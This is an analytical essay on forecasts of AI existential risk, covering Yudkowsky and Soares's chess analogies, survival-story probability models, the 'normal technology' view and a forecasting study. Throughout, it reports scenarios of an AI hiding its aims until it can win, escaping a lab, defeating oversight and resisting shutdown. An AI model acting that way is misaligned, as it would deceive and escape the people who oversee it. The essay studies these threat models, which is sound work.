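Yudkowsky set out the idea in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky doesn't know what moves Kasparov would make, and he admits that he is too weak a player to distinguish them from Mr. G's. For either player, he can only guess the move that looks best to him. He still believes that Kasparov is better, and the belief has content because it concerns how the game ends. He expects Kasparov to win, and a draw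 or a loss would be evidence against his belief.

His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a strange city. He can't tell which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town. He only has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and knows the city.

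In most forecasts, whatever lets you predict the outcome also lets you predict the steps. If a coin shows heads and someone turns it over every minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and the same rule gives the face at any earlier minute. Yudkowsky's knowledge of his friend lets him predict the destination but none of the turns.

In *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, Yudkowsky explains why the moves have to remain unknown. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict its move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have foreseen its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would succeed.

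Someone who can't name Deep Blue's next chess move can still put odds on it. If it has 20 legal moves and she has no idea which is best, she can give each one 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, could pick its moves at random using those same odds. Her predictions for each move would be the same for both players, but she would bet on Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue made a move she thought was bad, she would conclude that she had missed something, but she would consider the same move by RandomBlue a blunder.

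This partly answers Pinker's complaint that ignorance compounds along a chain. A navigator's errors add up because nothing corrects them, but a driver who finds a road closed takes another one, so a passenger who doesn't know the turns can still expect to reach the airport. That prediction fails if the passenger is wrong about where the driver wants to go, however well the driver drives.

Chess players can calculate how confident to be about the outcome of a game. In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. We can therefore expect a player rated 2800 to score about 99 points in 100 games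 against one rated 2000, without predicting any of the moves.

### The argument of the book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to superintelligence. They titled the introduction "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" and used the same heading on *Resources for Introduction*, the first page of an online supplement where they answer questions and objections.

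Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, explains the difference between hard and easy calls in a review with the same title as the book it discusses, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A hard call depends on details that small accidents could change. The book doesn't claim to predict when superintelligence will arrive, which techniques will produce it or how it would outwit people, and it tells a story about an AI called Sable only as an illustration. An easy call is about where things end up. For example, an ice cube will melt in a cup of water even though nobody can track the molecules, and the chess program Stockfish will beat you even though you can't say how.

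But the ice cube and the chess program are predictable for different reasons. Ice melts because the motions of a vast number of molecules average out according to laws that physicists have measured, while Stockfish wins because it selects moves for their results. A superintelligence would resemble Stockfish, so the near certainty that ice will melt doesn't apply to predictions about it.

Adler finds three main claims in the book, all familiar from the standard argument: a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would have unintended goals, it could best achieve those goals without happy, thriving humans around, and it would be capable enough to get its way.

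Yudkowsky and Soares support the first claim by pointing out that developers grow an AI more than they design it. Developers adjust trillions of numbers until the system behaves better, and they have no way to write a particular goal into it. Natural selection worked on humans in a similar way. It favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and one result was a love of ice cream. A biologist might have predicted the taste for fat and sugar, but probably not that people would want them frozen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AI systems with similarly odd preferences.

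Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the result is an easy call even if nobody can predict the goals, because very different goals require the same means, as Leahy said of resources. They call this instrumental convergence. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a robot that fetches coffee. It doesn't fear death, but it will avoid an oncoming truck if it is smart enough to notice that it can't fetch coffee after being run over. Another page, *Instrumental Convergence*, describes a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", none of which it could best get by leaving people happy, alive and free. The book considers reasons it might keep people anyway, as workers, trading partners or pets, and argues in each case that it could make something that served the purpose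 better.

They add that people would get only one try. While an AI is too weak to kill everyone, engineers can test it and fix what goes wrong. Once it is strong enough, their safeguards must already work, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Adler compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere, although a space agency can build another craft after a crash.

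### No rating for the open world

An Elo rating summarizes the results of many games. Yudkowsky could be confident about Kasparov because Kasparov had spent two decades beating grandmasters, and he could trust his friend to reach the airport partly because people drive to airports every day. No such record exists for humanity against an AI in the open world, so nobody can estimate d, the rating difference. The definition of superintelligence leaves open how far ahead of people the machine would be and how much that advantage would help in a conflict.

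The strength of this argument depends on the domain. An adult who knows tic-tac-toe can draw against any machine, because the game is so simple that people have already found perfect play. Yudkowsky grants this exception for very simple, closed domains. The world is not one of them, and in *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) treats its openness as a reason for alarm. A novice can't imagine every move a chess program might make, but he knows it won't act outside the game, for example by knocking the board over. He would have no such assurance with a superintelligence. That is a good reason not to trust a list of defenses, but it also makes the winner harder to predict, because nobody knows all the rules that apply in the world.

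Some limits apply to every player. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of weather, which is chaotic, so small uncertainties grow exponentially. After about ten days, detailed simulations do worse than a guess from the local historical climate, and greater intelligence can't recover information that nobody measured. But a driver doesn't need to foresee the traffic an hour ahead, because he can react to it. Chaos is therefore a serious problem for a plan that has to work without adjustment, such as releasing a virus and hoping it reaches everyone, but a smaller one for a plan the AI can revise as it goes.

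The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Adler quotes, fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory, spread across the internet and do a lot of damage. He doesn't expect it to cause extinction, partly because he doubts that being so intelligent makes that much difference. Yudkowsky has mocked a related attitude in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about a chess player who is sure that nobody can be strictly better than top-tier players like himself. The parable is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks nothing can exceed human ability, but Lee can accept that machines will be far more intelligent than people and still question what that intelligence would let them do.

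### Playing without a queen

We can use chess to answer a small version of Lee's question, because a strong player can start a game with some pieces missing. Players call this giving odds.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity's chances against a superintelligent AI to an amateur's chances against a chess grandmaster, and said the details of the fight didn't matter. In 2023 the blogger titotal tested this comparison in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* He estimated his own rating at about 1100 and that of the engine Stockfish at 3549, which by the Elo formula gave him about one win in 1.3 million games. He then played ten games with Stockfish's queen removed and lost only one.

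The formula predicts a 90% score for someone rated about 380 points above Stockfish, so the missing queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to him. He kept his pieces protected and exchanged them whenever he could, which made his extra queen count for more. He won about half the time when Stockfish was missing two bishops, but played roughly fifty games before his first win when it was missing only a rook. He concluded that some imbalance of resources is always too large for intelligence to overcome, and that humanity might have such an advantage over an AI if people discovered it while it still depended on them for electricity and computers.

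But Stockfish wasn't built to play without a queen. It looks for the best move against an opponent who will find the best reply, so it may pass up a trap that an amateur would fall into. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary networks of a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero, also played badly with pieces missing. When a bishop was gone, the network seemed to play as if it were still there. So the developers trained a network for odds games, and it learned to exploit the mistakes that people typically make.

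*I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) relays a survey of games in which each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move. To break even against Leela without its queen, a person needed a blitz rating on the website Lichess of 2767 when Leela played White and 2607 when it played Black. Both figures are more than 1,400 points above titotal's rating of 1200. By the rating formula, he could expect about one point from 8,000 games with Leela playing White, although the formula is unreliable across such a large gap and he would do better with more time.

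Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the Leela bots, then offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. As he recounts in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player and one extra second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won, 20 to 14. The runner-up lost 25 to 32.

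People do better against the chess engine Leela when they have time to think. At a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela played without a rook against opponents who had 90 minutes for a game. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins for Leela, 8 draws and 5 losses against players with an average rating of 2166. Leela's performance rating was about 2321, almost 600 points below its rating with the same handicap in blitz against much stronger players. Opponents still needed at least 97% accuracy in the games they won.

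These results probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, suspects that people who start winning stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. He also thinks players copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. A reader of his post who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in his life played Leela without its bishops and knights, and won within about ten attempts. titotal was right that a large enough handicap defeats any engine, but he misjudged how large it has to be because he had measured it with an engine that hadn't learned to play with a handicap.

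A chess handicap that looked decisive in 2023 stopped being decisive once somebody trained an engine to overcome it. That should worry anyone who feels safe because humans have the armies and the power stations. But Leela's developers could train and test it on as many games as they liked, and losing had no consequences for it. An AI plotting against humanity couldn't rehearse, and one failed attempt might get it shut down, so it too may have only the "one try" that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about.

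They could answer, as a reader of titotal did, that the AI can choose when to begin and would hide until it was sure of winning. People might also give up their advantage by putting AI in charge of more and more of what they own.

### Whose side the player is on

Under the rules of chess, your opponent's goal is to beat you. The driver in Yudkowsky's other example wants you to catch your flight, so the better he drives, the more confident you can be that you will catch it. The same reasoning that predicts extinction from a hostile superintelligence would predict a very good future from a friendly one. Competence makes an outcome predictable only if you know the goal, and skeptics such as Pinker dispute what a superintelligence's goal would be.

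Instrumental convergence provides only part of the case for predicting the outcome without knowing the AI's goal. The coffee robot has a reason to avoid the truck, but it would have a reason to abolish all traffic only if that were easy and it cared about little except coffee. People who want coffee could often get it sooner by pushing past the line, but nearly all of them wait because they want other things as well. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people evolved to care about one another and an AI did not, and that a superintelligence could get what it wanted at humanity's expense with almost no risk to itself. The first part of that reply assumes that training won't give an AI that kind of concern for others, which is again the point in dispute.

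It also matters how one counts goals. A point picked at random on the globe would most likely be in the ocean, but very few taxi passengers ask to go there. Likewise, even if most possible goals are dangerous, that may tell us little about the goals developers will produce by training on human writing and rewarding helpful behavior. The doomers' best response is the ice cream example. Their argument doesn't require training to pick a goal at random, only to miss the intended one, because they think a superintelligence would turn even a near miss into a disaster. The disagreement is therefore about how close training must get to the intended goal to avoid disaster.

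### The book's reviewers

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is deliberately blunt. In his review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute believes the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped messages and may respond to a clear one. Reviewers disagreed about the book. According to its Wikipedia article, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in The New York Times, while The Guardian's nonfiction books editor thought that anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments. Alexander found something useful in every review except the one in the Times. A page collecting Alexander's notes on the book repeats Adler's observation that the Times faulted it for never defining superintelligence, although it does so on page 4.

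The more serious critics accepted that AI might be dangerous but disputed the claim that the outcome is easy to predict. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, argued in September 2025 that the one-try argument depends on a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves gradually, she wrote, people will encounter many systems of intermediate ability, learn from their failures and perhaps use these systems to help with the next ones. She complained that the argument relied on a very rapid takeoff without a proper defense of that assumption.

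Max Harms, a researcher at their institute, replied that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried, and the lessons from weaker systems may not apply to it. Adler reports a similar answer to the suggestion that developers could catch a misaligned system early and switch it off, namely that their method for catching it would have to work the first time. He says he is torn, because he feels that such precautions should add some safety. Harms is right that there must be a first dangerous system, but Collier can accept that and still expect people to be much better prepared for it after ten years of near misses than after a jump over a weekend. Gradual progress therefore makes the outcome harder to predict, even though it doesn't guarantee safety.

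The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, published a short critical review the same month. He thought the comparison with evolution was weak because evolution couldn't look ahead, whereas developers can examine an AI's behavior in many situations and correct it. He also objected to the step from imperfect goals to catastrophic ones, since an AI with odd preferences might still choose a modest, certain reward over a risky attempt to take over the world. The reply has to be that a superintelligence wouldn't find the attempt risky. That may be true of the most powerful systems, but not of the weaker ones that come before them, which MacAskill hopes people could make deals with and learn from.

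Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In particular, he thought they assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas the models his company studies are psychologically much more complicated, with a range of humanlike personas picked up from their training data.

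Yudkowsky and Soares don't quite assume that. The AI in their supplement may care about ten million things, and their book describes tenacity as a property of winning moves, not of an obsessive mind. An AI good at getting results will tend to find such moves whatever its personality. Amodei's objection still counts against their level of confidence, because a system with many humanlike motives might well have some that restrain it.

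Amodei also makes a more modest argument that doesn't specify the steps. He wrote that AI models behave in strange ways for all sorts of reasons, and that some of those behaviors could be coherent, persistent and destructive in a very capable system. He thought this was plausible enough to be an existential danger, even without a particular story about how it would happen. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't support the confident claim in the book's title that everyone dies.

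### When a forecast can skip the path

In early 1991, a person could reasonably have predicted that the American-led coalition would drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, without seeing the battle plan. The coalition had announced its aim, and it was superior in the kind of fighting that would decide the war. Someone who reasoned the same way about Afghanistan ten years later would have been wrong. The United States was far stronger by almost any measure, but its strength was in winning battles, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

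To predict the outcome without the steps, a forecaster therefore needs evidence about what the stronger side wants, or evidence that everything it might plausibly want leads to the same outcome. The forecaster also needs evidence that this side is superior in the contest that will actually take place, from the positions in which the two sides will start. The stronger side must also be able to correct its course when something goes wrong, or its small failures will add up, as Pinker says. If people knew that a system far more capable than humanity was trying to kill everyone and already controlled the means to do so, it would be foolish to ask for its plan before worrying. For a system that nobody has built, the aim is the least certain of these conditions, and someone who sees a 30% chance that an AI's goals would require getting rid of people can't use the chess argument to reach a 90% chance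 of extinction.

The forecast must also be no more specific than the goal justifies. Yudkowsky's prediction that Kasparov would win covered an immense number of possible final positions. In most of them, the loser still has pieces on the board, because a player can checkmate without capturing everything. Likewise, anyone who predicts that an AI with decisive power would cause extinction must also explain why the survivors would be in its way.

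## The case that skeptics must explain how humanity survives

Skeptics who predict that AI won't kill everyone seldom explain how humanity will survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* (2025) that they should. Their argument starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that at least one premise is false. A survival story explains how a premise turns out to be false.

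The philosophers use "destroy" to cover extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't include a world in which AI systems govern but leave people largely free in their private lives. They also look ahead a few thousand years, so their results aren't comparable with Hubinger's estimate that AI kills all humans within ten years.

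### Four ways to survive

The first premise fails if scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough, which Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau. One argument for a plateau, similar to Pinker's, is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so superintelligence may not make sense. The philosophers answer that AI could be dangerous without superintelligence if millions of systems with roughly human ability controlled much of the economy and many weapons. They add that AI could speed up its own improvement, and that more computing power has so far improved models fairly predictably. Defenders of a plateau reply that bigger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human text to train on. Such obstacles might delay powerful AI for decades, but they would have to last for millennia for a plateau to explain humanity's survival.

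*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is an example of skepticism based on technical limits. It classes faults of current models, such as invented facts and excessive deference to users, as observable, solvable problems rather than early signs of superintelligence. That may be right, but faults that engineers can fix won't stop them from building more powerful systems.

Humanity could also survive by banning AI research, which Cappelen and colleagues call a "cultural plateau". Governments would first have to agree that AI threatens everyone's survival, then give up its benefits, and then trust their rivals to do the same. The alarm of September 2026 may have made agreement on the danger easier, but it didn't end the race. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could plausibly lead to a ban, and they cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended airship travel, and the nuclear accidents that slowed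 reactor building. But a ban would also have to last, and even the American retreat from nuclear power after Three Mile Island lasted only decades, with two new reactors opening in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

This makes Cappelen and colleagues worry that a safety success could backfire. Suppose that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is frightened enough to ban anything, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the system and destroys humanity. They therefore want people to prepare to turn an accident into support for a ban, though they don't propose causing an accident. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object that there may be no useful accident, because a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win. They would rather rely on workers' anger at losing their jobs, and suggest that the safety movement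 might even favor faster automation for a while to provoke it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they couldn't think of a good example of labor unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field. New Jersey still prohibits drivers from pumping their own gas, but the Luddites failed.

If extremely powerful AI does arrive, it may not aim to destroy anyone. Cappelen and colleagues call this story alignment, and the AI needn't be morally perfect for it to hold. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. But they expect companies to train AI workers to advance one firm's interests against another's, which will put those workers in conflict with some humans. Instrumental convergence could also set an AI with harmless goals against people. If an AI did ignore humanity and leave, its developers would build another that they could use. The philosophers also doubt that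 the familiar method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers can keep humanity safe in the long run.

Svarc (2025) replied in *Defending Alignment* that conflict doesn't entail destruction. Nation-states favor their own people, arm themselves and quarrel, but nobody concludes from that alone that they will wipe out humanity. Anyone who feared they would should describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the leaders who might use them. Svarc also pointed out that a father may want some power to look after his children without wanting ever more of it. To make instrumental convergence frightening, the philosophers would have to show that for a wide range of goals, an AI's best plan is to seek power even if that destroys humanity.

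Cappelen and colleagues answered that states deter one another because each can hurt the other, and humans may be unable to hurt a superintelligence. They added that they had claimed only to give reasons for rating alignment's chances lower, not to prove that it would fail. This is a fair defense of a probability, but it is much weaker than their second premise, that powerful AI will destroy humanity.

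Svarc also argued that the point about selection supports the opposite conclusion, because if companies have reasons not to build an AI that ignores people, they have much stronger reasons not to build one that wants to kill them. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry defends a related view against scientists who warn of "evolvable AI". He and Simon Friederich have compared AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility. The comparison is reassuring about bad behavior that developers can see, but less so about bad behavior that an AI hides.

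In the remaining story, oversight, people must survive AI that is both powerful and hostile by reliably detecting such systems, perhaps with a lie detector for AI, and disabling them. Cappelen and colleagues object that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a tired guard or a faulty switch, and that small risks add up over thousands of years. A 1 in 10,000 chance of fatal failure each year would add up to about 0.1% over ten years and 26% over 3,000. AI could help improve the safeguards, but the philosophers expect periods when its new abilities outpace them. They also suspect that anyone with a perfectly controlled system would soon give up a little control for a lot more power.

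A skeptic could accept this long-run argument for the year 5000 and still think Coxon was wrong about 2030. The yearly risk might also fall. If it started at 1 in 10,000 and halved every decade, the total risk would never exceed about 0.2%. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the difficulty of making AI accept shutdown supports fears of existential catastrophe, though it warns that some technical solutions greatly reduce performance.

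### Multiplying the failures

Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true, so it perishes only if they all fail. Cappelen and colleagues picture them as slices of Swiss cheese, in which the holes must line up for the danger to get through. Their formula is

P(doom) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

where t is the chance of a technical plateau, c the chance that a ban works if there is no technical plateau, a the chance of alignment if neither plateau happens, and o the chance that oversight works if everything else has failed.

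All but the first are conditional probabilities. The philosophers explain why with a castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue. To work out his chances, he needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first one doesn't. This matters for AI because the failures may share a cause. If companies race so hard that no ban holds, they may also skimp on alignment, so *a* has to be the chance of alignment given that race.

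Cappelen and colleagues work through five imaginary people:

| Chance that the story succeeds, if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
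| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and the pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the optimist's. The philosophers mistakenly describe this as the difference between the two estimates of humanity's chance of survival, which are 99.99% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist. They also report a P(doom) of 24% to 81% for someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, but the lower figure should be 32%.

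A single input can change the result a lot. If the alignment fan raises the probability of alignment from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, P(doom) falls from 21.6% to 4.3%. If he lowers it to 10%, P(doom) rises to 38.9%. The same increase in a story's probability matters more when that probability is already high. Raising it from 90% to 99% divides P(doom) by ten, while raising it from 10% to 19% reduces P(doom) by only a tenth.

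Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the danger is significant, at least 5% or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity still needs more than 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5%. To reach one in a million, a skeptic would need about 97% confidence in each of the four stories. Dividing one guess into four is a useful check on extreme confidence and makes it easier to see where people disagree. But it doesn't show that 5% is right, because nobody has measured any of the inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, had argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates.

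### Asking a skeptic which story

A skeptic who puts the risk very low must be confident in at least one story about how humanity survives, or fairly confident in several, and a doomer can ask which. Pinker, for example, seems to rely largely on alignment, because he doesn't expect engineers to give machines a desire for power, so he should care a lot about evidence of what goals training produces. Someone who relies on a technical plateau could ignore that evidence, but would have to change their mind if AI kept improving.

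How a skeptic expects humanity to survive also affects what they should support. If scientific barriers will keep AI from becoming dangerous enough to cause extinction, nobody has to do much about that risk. If people will survive by detecting hostile systems and switching them off, somebody has to pay for the tools, and a skeptic who counts on this can't consistently call that spending a waste. Cappelen and colleagues add that anyone who counts on alignment may have reason to treat AI systems well, since systems that people try to dominate might become rivals.

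Skeptics have to explain how humanity survives only if they predict that it will, not if they are merely dissenting in Walton and Macagno's sense. Cappelen and colleagues write that their approach puts the burden of proof on skeptics. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, concludes more modestly from the same approach that neither side may treat its own view as the default, which is easier to defend. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues decline to discuss how AI would destroy humanity, so a skeptic can reasonably ask for a mechanism in return, as Svarc did.

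### Surviving some other way

Dung's main objection was that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, there could be many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile and beyond human control, with none able to take over because the others would stop it, much as people have stopped any one person from destroying humanity. If the list leaves out a real route to survival, the formula overestimates P(doom), so Dung treats its answer as an upper bound. Arguments that add up particular routes to destruction can miss some routes, so they give a lower bound. His suggestion to use both is sensible, but the bounds can be wrong if the estimates behind them are wrong. Someone who is far too hopeful about alignment will get an "upper bound" that is too low.

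Cappelen and colleagues accepted the extra story. In a simple model, if half of the AI systems were friendly and all of them bargained peacefully, humanity might keep about half of the world's resources, which is safer than relying on one system. But the systems might fight instead, or the hostile ones might be more capable. Cappelen and colleagues also agreed that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubted that it is much too high. They compared it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Once you have considered illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter, he is unlikely to stay away for a reason you never thought of. But people know from experience why guests miss parties, and nobody has any experience of living with superintelligence.

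The formula also treats each safeguard as either working or failing, as though powerful AI were a single event. If AI becomes powerful gradually and at different times in different fields, people might survive through a mixture of partial limits, local bans, mostly decent goals and imperfect monitoring. Flying became safe in roughly this way. Nobody in 1930 could have named the reform that would make it safe, because no single reform did. Investigators studied crashes, and engineers and regulators dealt with one cause after another. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this worked because most people weren't on the planes that crashed and could learn from what went wrong, whereas with superintelligence there would be no second try.

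Gradual change isn't always reassuring, either. Vredenburgh, another philosopher who responded to the paper, compared some AI risks to a financial crisis. Banks that lend to one another can appear sound while the whole system becomes fragile, until one shock brings many of them down. If institutions came to depend on AI in the same way, people could be in danger even after the technology stopped improving. Cappelen and colleagues replied that AI able to cause extinction slowly wouldn't count as a technical plateau under their definition. That keeps their scheme consistent, but a skeptic who relies on a plateau then has to rule out slow disasters as well as sudden ones.

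A skeptic may also be right without having a story. A healthy 40-year-old can't say how he will avoid every accident and illness over the next ten years, but he should expect to live because most people like him do. His lack of a plan is weak evidence that he will die. It would be stronger evidence if he were about to cross a desert, where survivors usually have a plan. Skeptics who think AI resembles earlier technologies see humanity's situation as closer to ordinary life, while doomers see it as closer to the desert crossing. So a demand for survival stories will worry only people who already think the danger is unusual.

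Skeptics complain that the case for extinction is a long chain of guesses, but Cappelen and colleagues answer with another chain of guesses, about how likely each survival story is to fail. The result also depends on how many stories they count. If each story has a 50% chance of failing, four stories give a P(doom) of 6.25%, but eight would give 0.4%, and a skeptic who thought of more could lower it further. Doomers who accept this method can't object when skeptics multiply such guesses.

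### Keeping control by ordinary means

Some skeptics do explain how they expect people to keep control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society, but see it as a tool that people can and should control, without needing drastic policies or a technical breakthrough.

One of their reasons is that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, building products with it, and diffusion, in which people adopt those products and organizations adapt to them. A model can do well on a test and still be of little use at work. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, but researchers at one hospital system found that it had missed about two-thirds of the cases there. In safety-critical fields, according to *AI as Normal Technology*,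 adoption runs decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators are slow to change. Slow adoption would give people time to find problems while AI still had limited responsibilities.

Their other reason is that capability isn't the same as power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep capable AI systems from gaining power by monitoring them, giving them only the access a task requires and installing automatic cutoffs. An AI that misread its instructions as badly as the paper clip machine would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it large ones. They consider deception by AI an engineering problem that developers can work on. For catastrophic risks in general, they recommend making society resilient enough to absorb failures it didn't prevent.

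This is closest to the oversight story, but it relies on many imperfect safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues would say that something will eventually get past all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a resilient society would recover, which is true unless the failure kills everyone or leaves an AI in permanent control. They don't settle that point, and they explain in a note to readers of *AI as Normal Technology* that they are stating a worldview and haven't tried to answer every counterargument.

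oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. A further reply concerns the people who are supposed to stay in control. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, argues that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China would speed up adoption. In *AI 2027*, both countries create special economic zones to escape some of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor count on. This objection is hard to dismiss, because a limit on an AI's access only works while people keep it in place, and a company that drops the limit may get ahead of one that doesn't.

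In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published a list of their points of agreement in Asterisk. One was that strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less everything people can, would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how humanity survives therefore depends on AI developing or spreading slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and on safeguards that work. If organizations start giving AI systems broad access within a few years instead of a few decades, that account will be much less convincing.

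## Where the two camps differ when their reasoning is studied

Doomers often suspect that skeptics haven't understood the argument for extinction risk, and skeptics suspect that doomers talk mostly to one another. If either camp were right, a long conversation between them should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, arranged one in April and May 2023.

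### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had already held a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly political ones less than two years ahead. They thought extinction by AI was much less likely than the experts did, and neither group persuaded the other. Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the argument before and had too little time to consider it alongside a dozen other questions.

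The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes the follow-up as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that eleven skeptics and eleven "concerned" participants took part. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and others who knew AI well from their research. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

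The skeptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history. Everyone then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

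By the end, the skeptics' median P(doom) by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of those six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had reacted to GPT-4. The skeptics' arguments therefore account for only part of an already small drop.

P(doom) in this study meant the probability of extinction or of a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. That is narrower than the usual meaning of existential catastrophe, since an AI that took permanent control and left billions of people alive wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered an estimate because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than a collapse. But the definition explains little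 of the gap between the groups. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics.

It isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration to end with neither side changing its mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

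The study is decent evidence against Alexander's explanation, because these skeptics spent two working weeks on the argument and could summarize it well, but still weren't persuaded. It is much weaker evidence of how common each view is, because the institute picked people who disagreed. It also can't separate a skeptic's way of thinking from a superforecaster's. People who predict well one year ahead may not predict well for the year 2100, and nobody has yet been able to check.

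### How to price a crux

The participants' main task was to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the institute's staff came up with about 250. A good crux must be able to change a person's estimate a lot, and its answer must be uncertain. A robot army marching on Washington would convince most skeptics, but few people expect one by 2030, so it is a poor crux.

To score a crux, a participant states how likely it is to happen, and what her P(doom) would be if it happened and if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone with a P(doom) of 25% who thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her P(doom) will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two average out to her present estimate:

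0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

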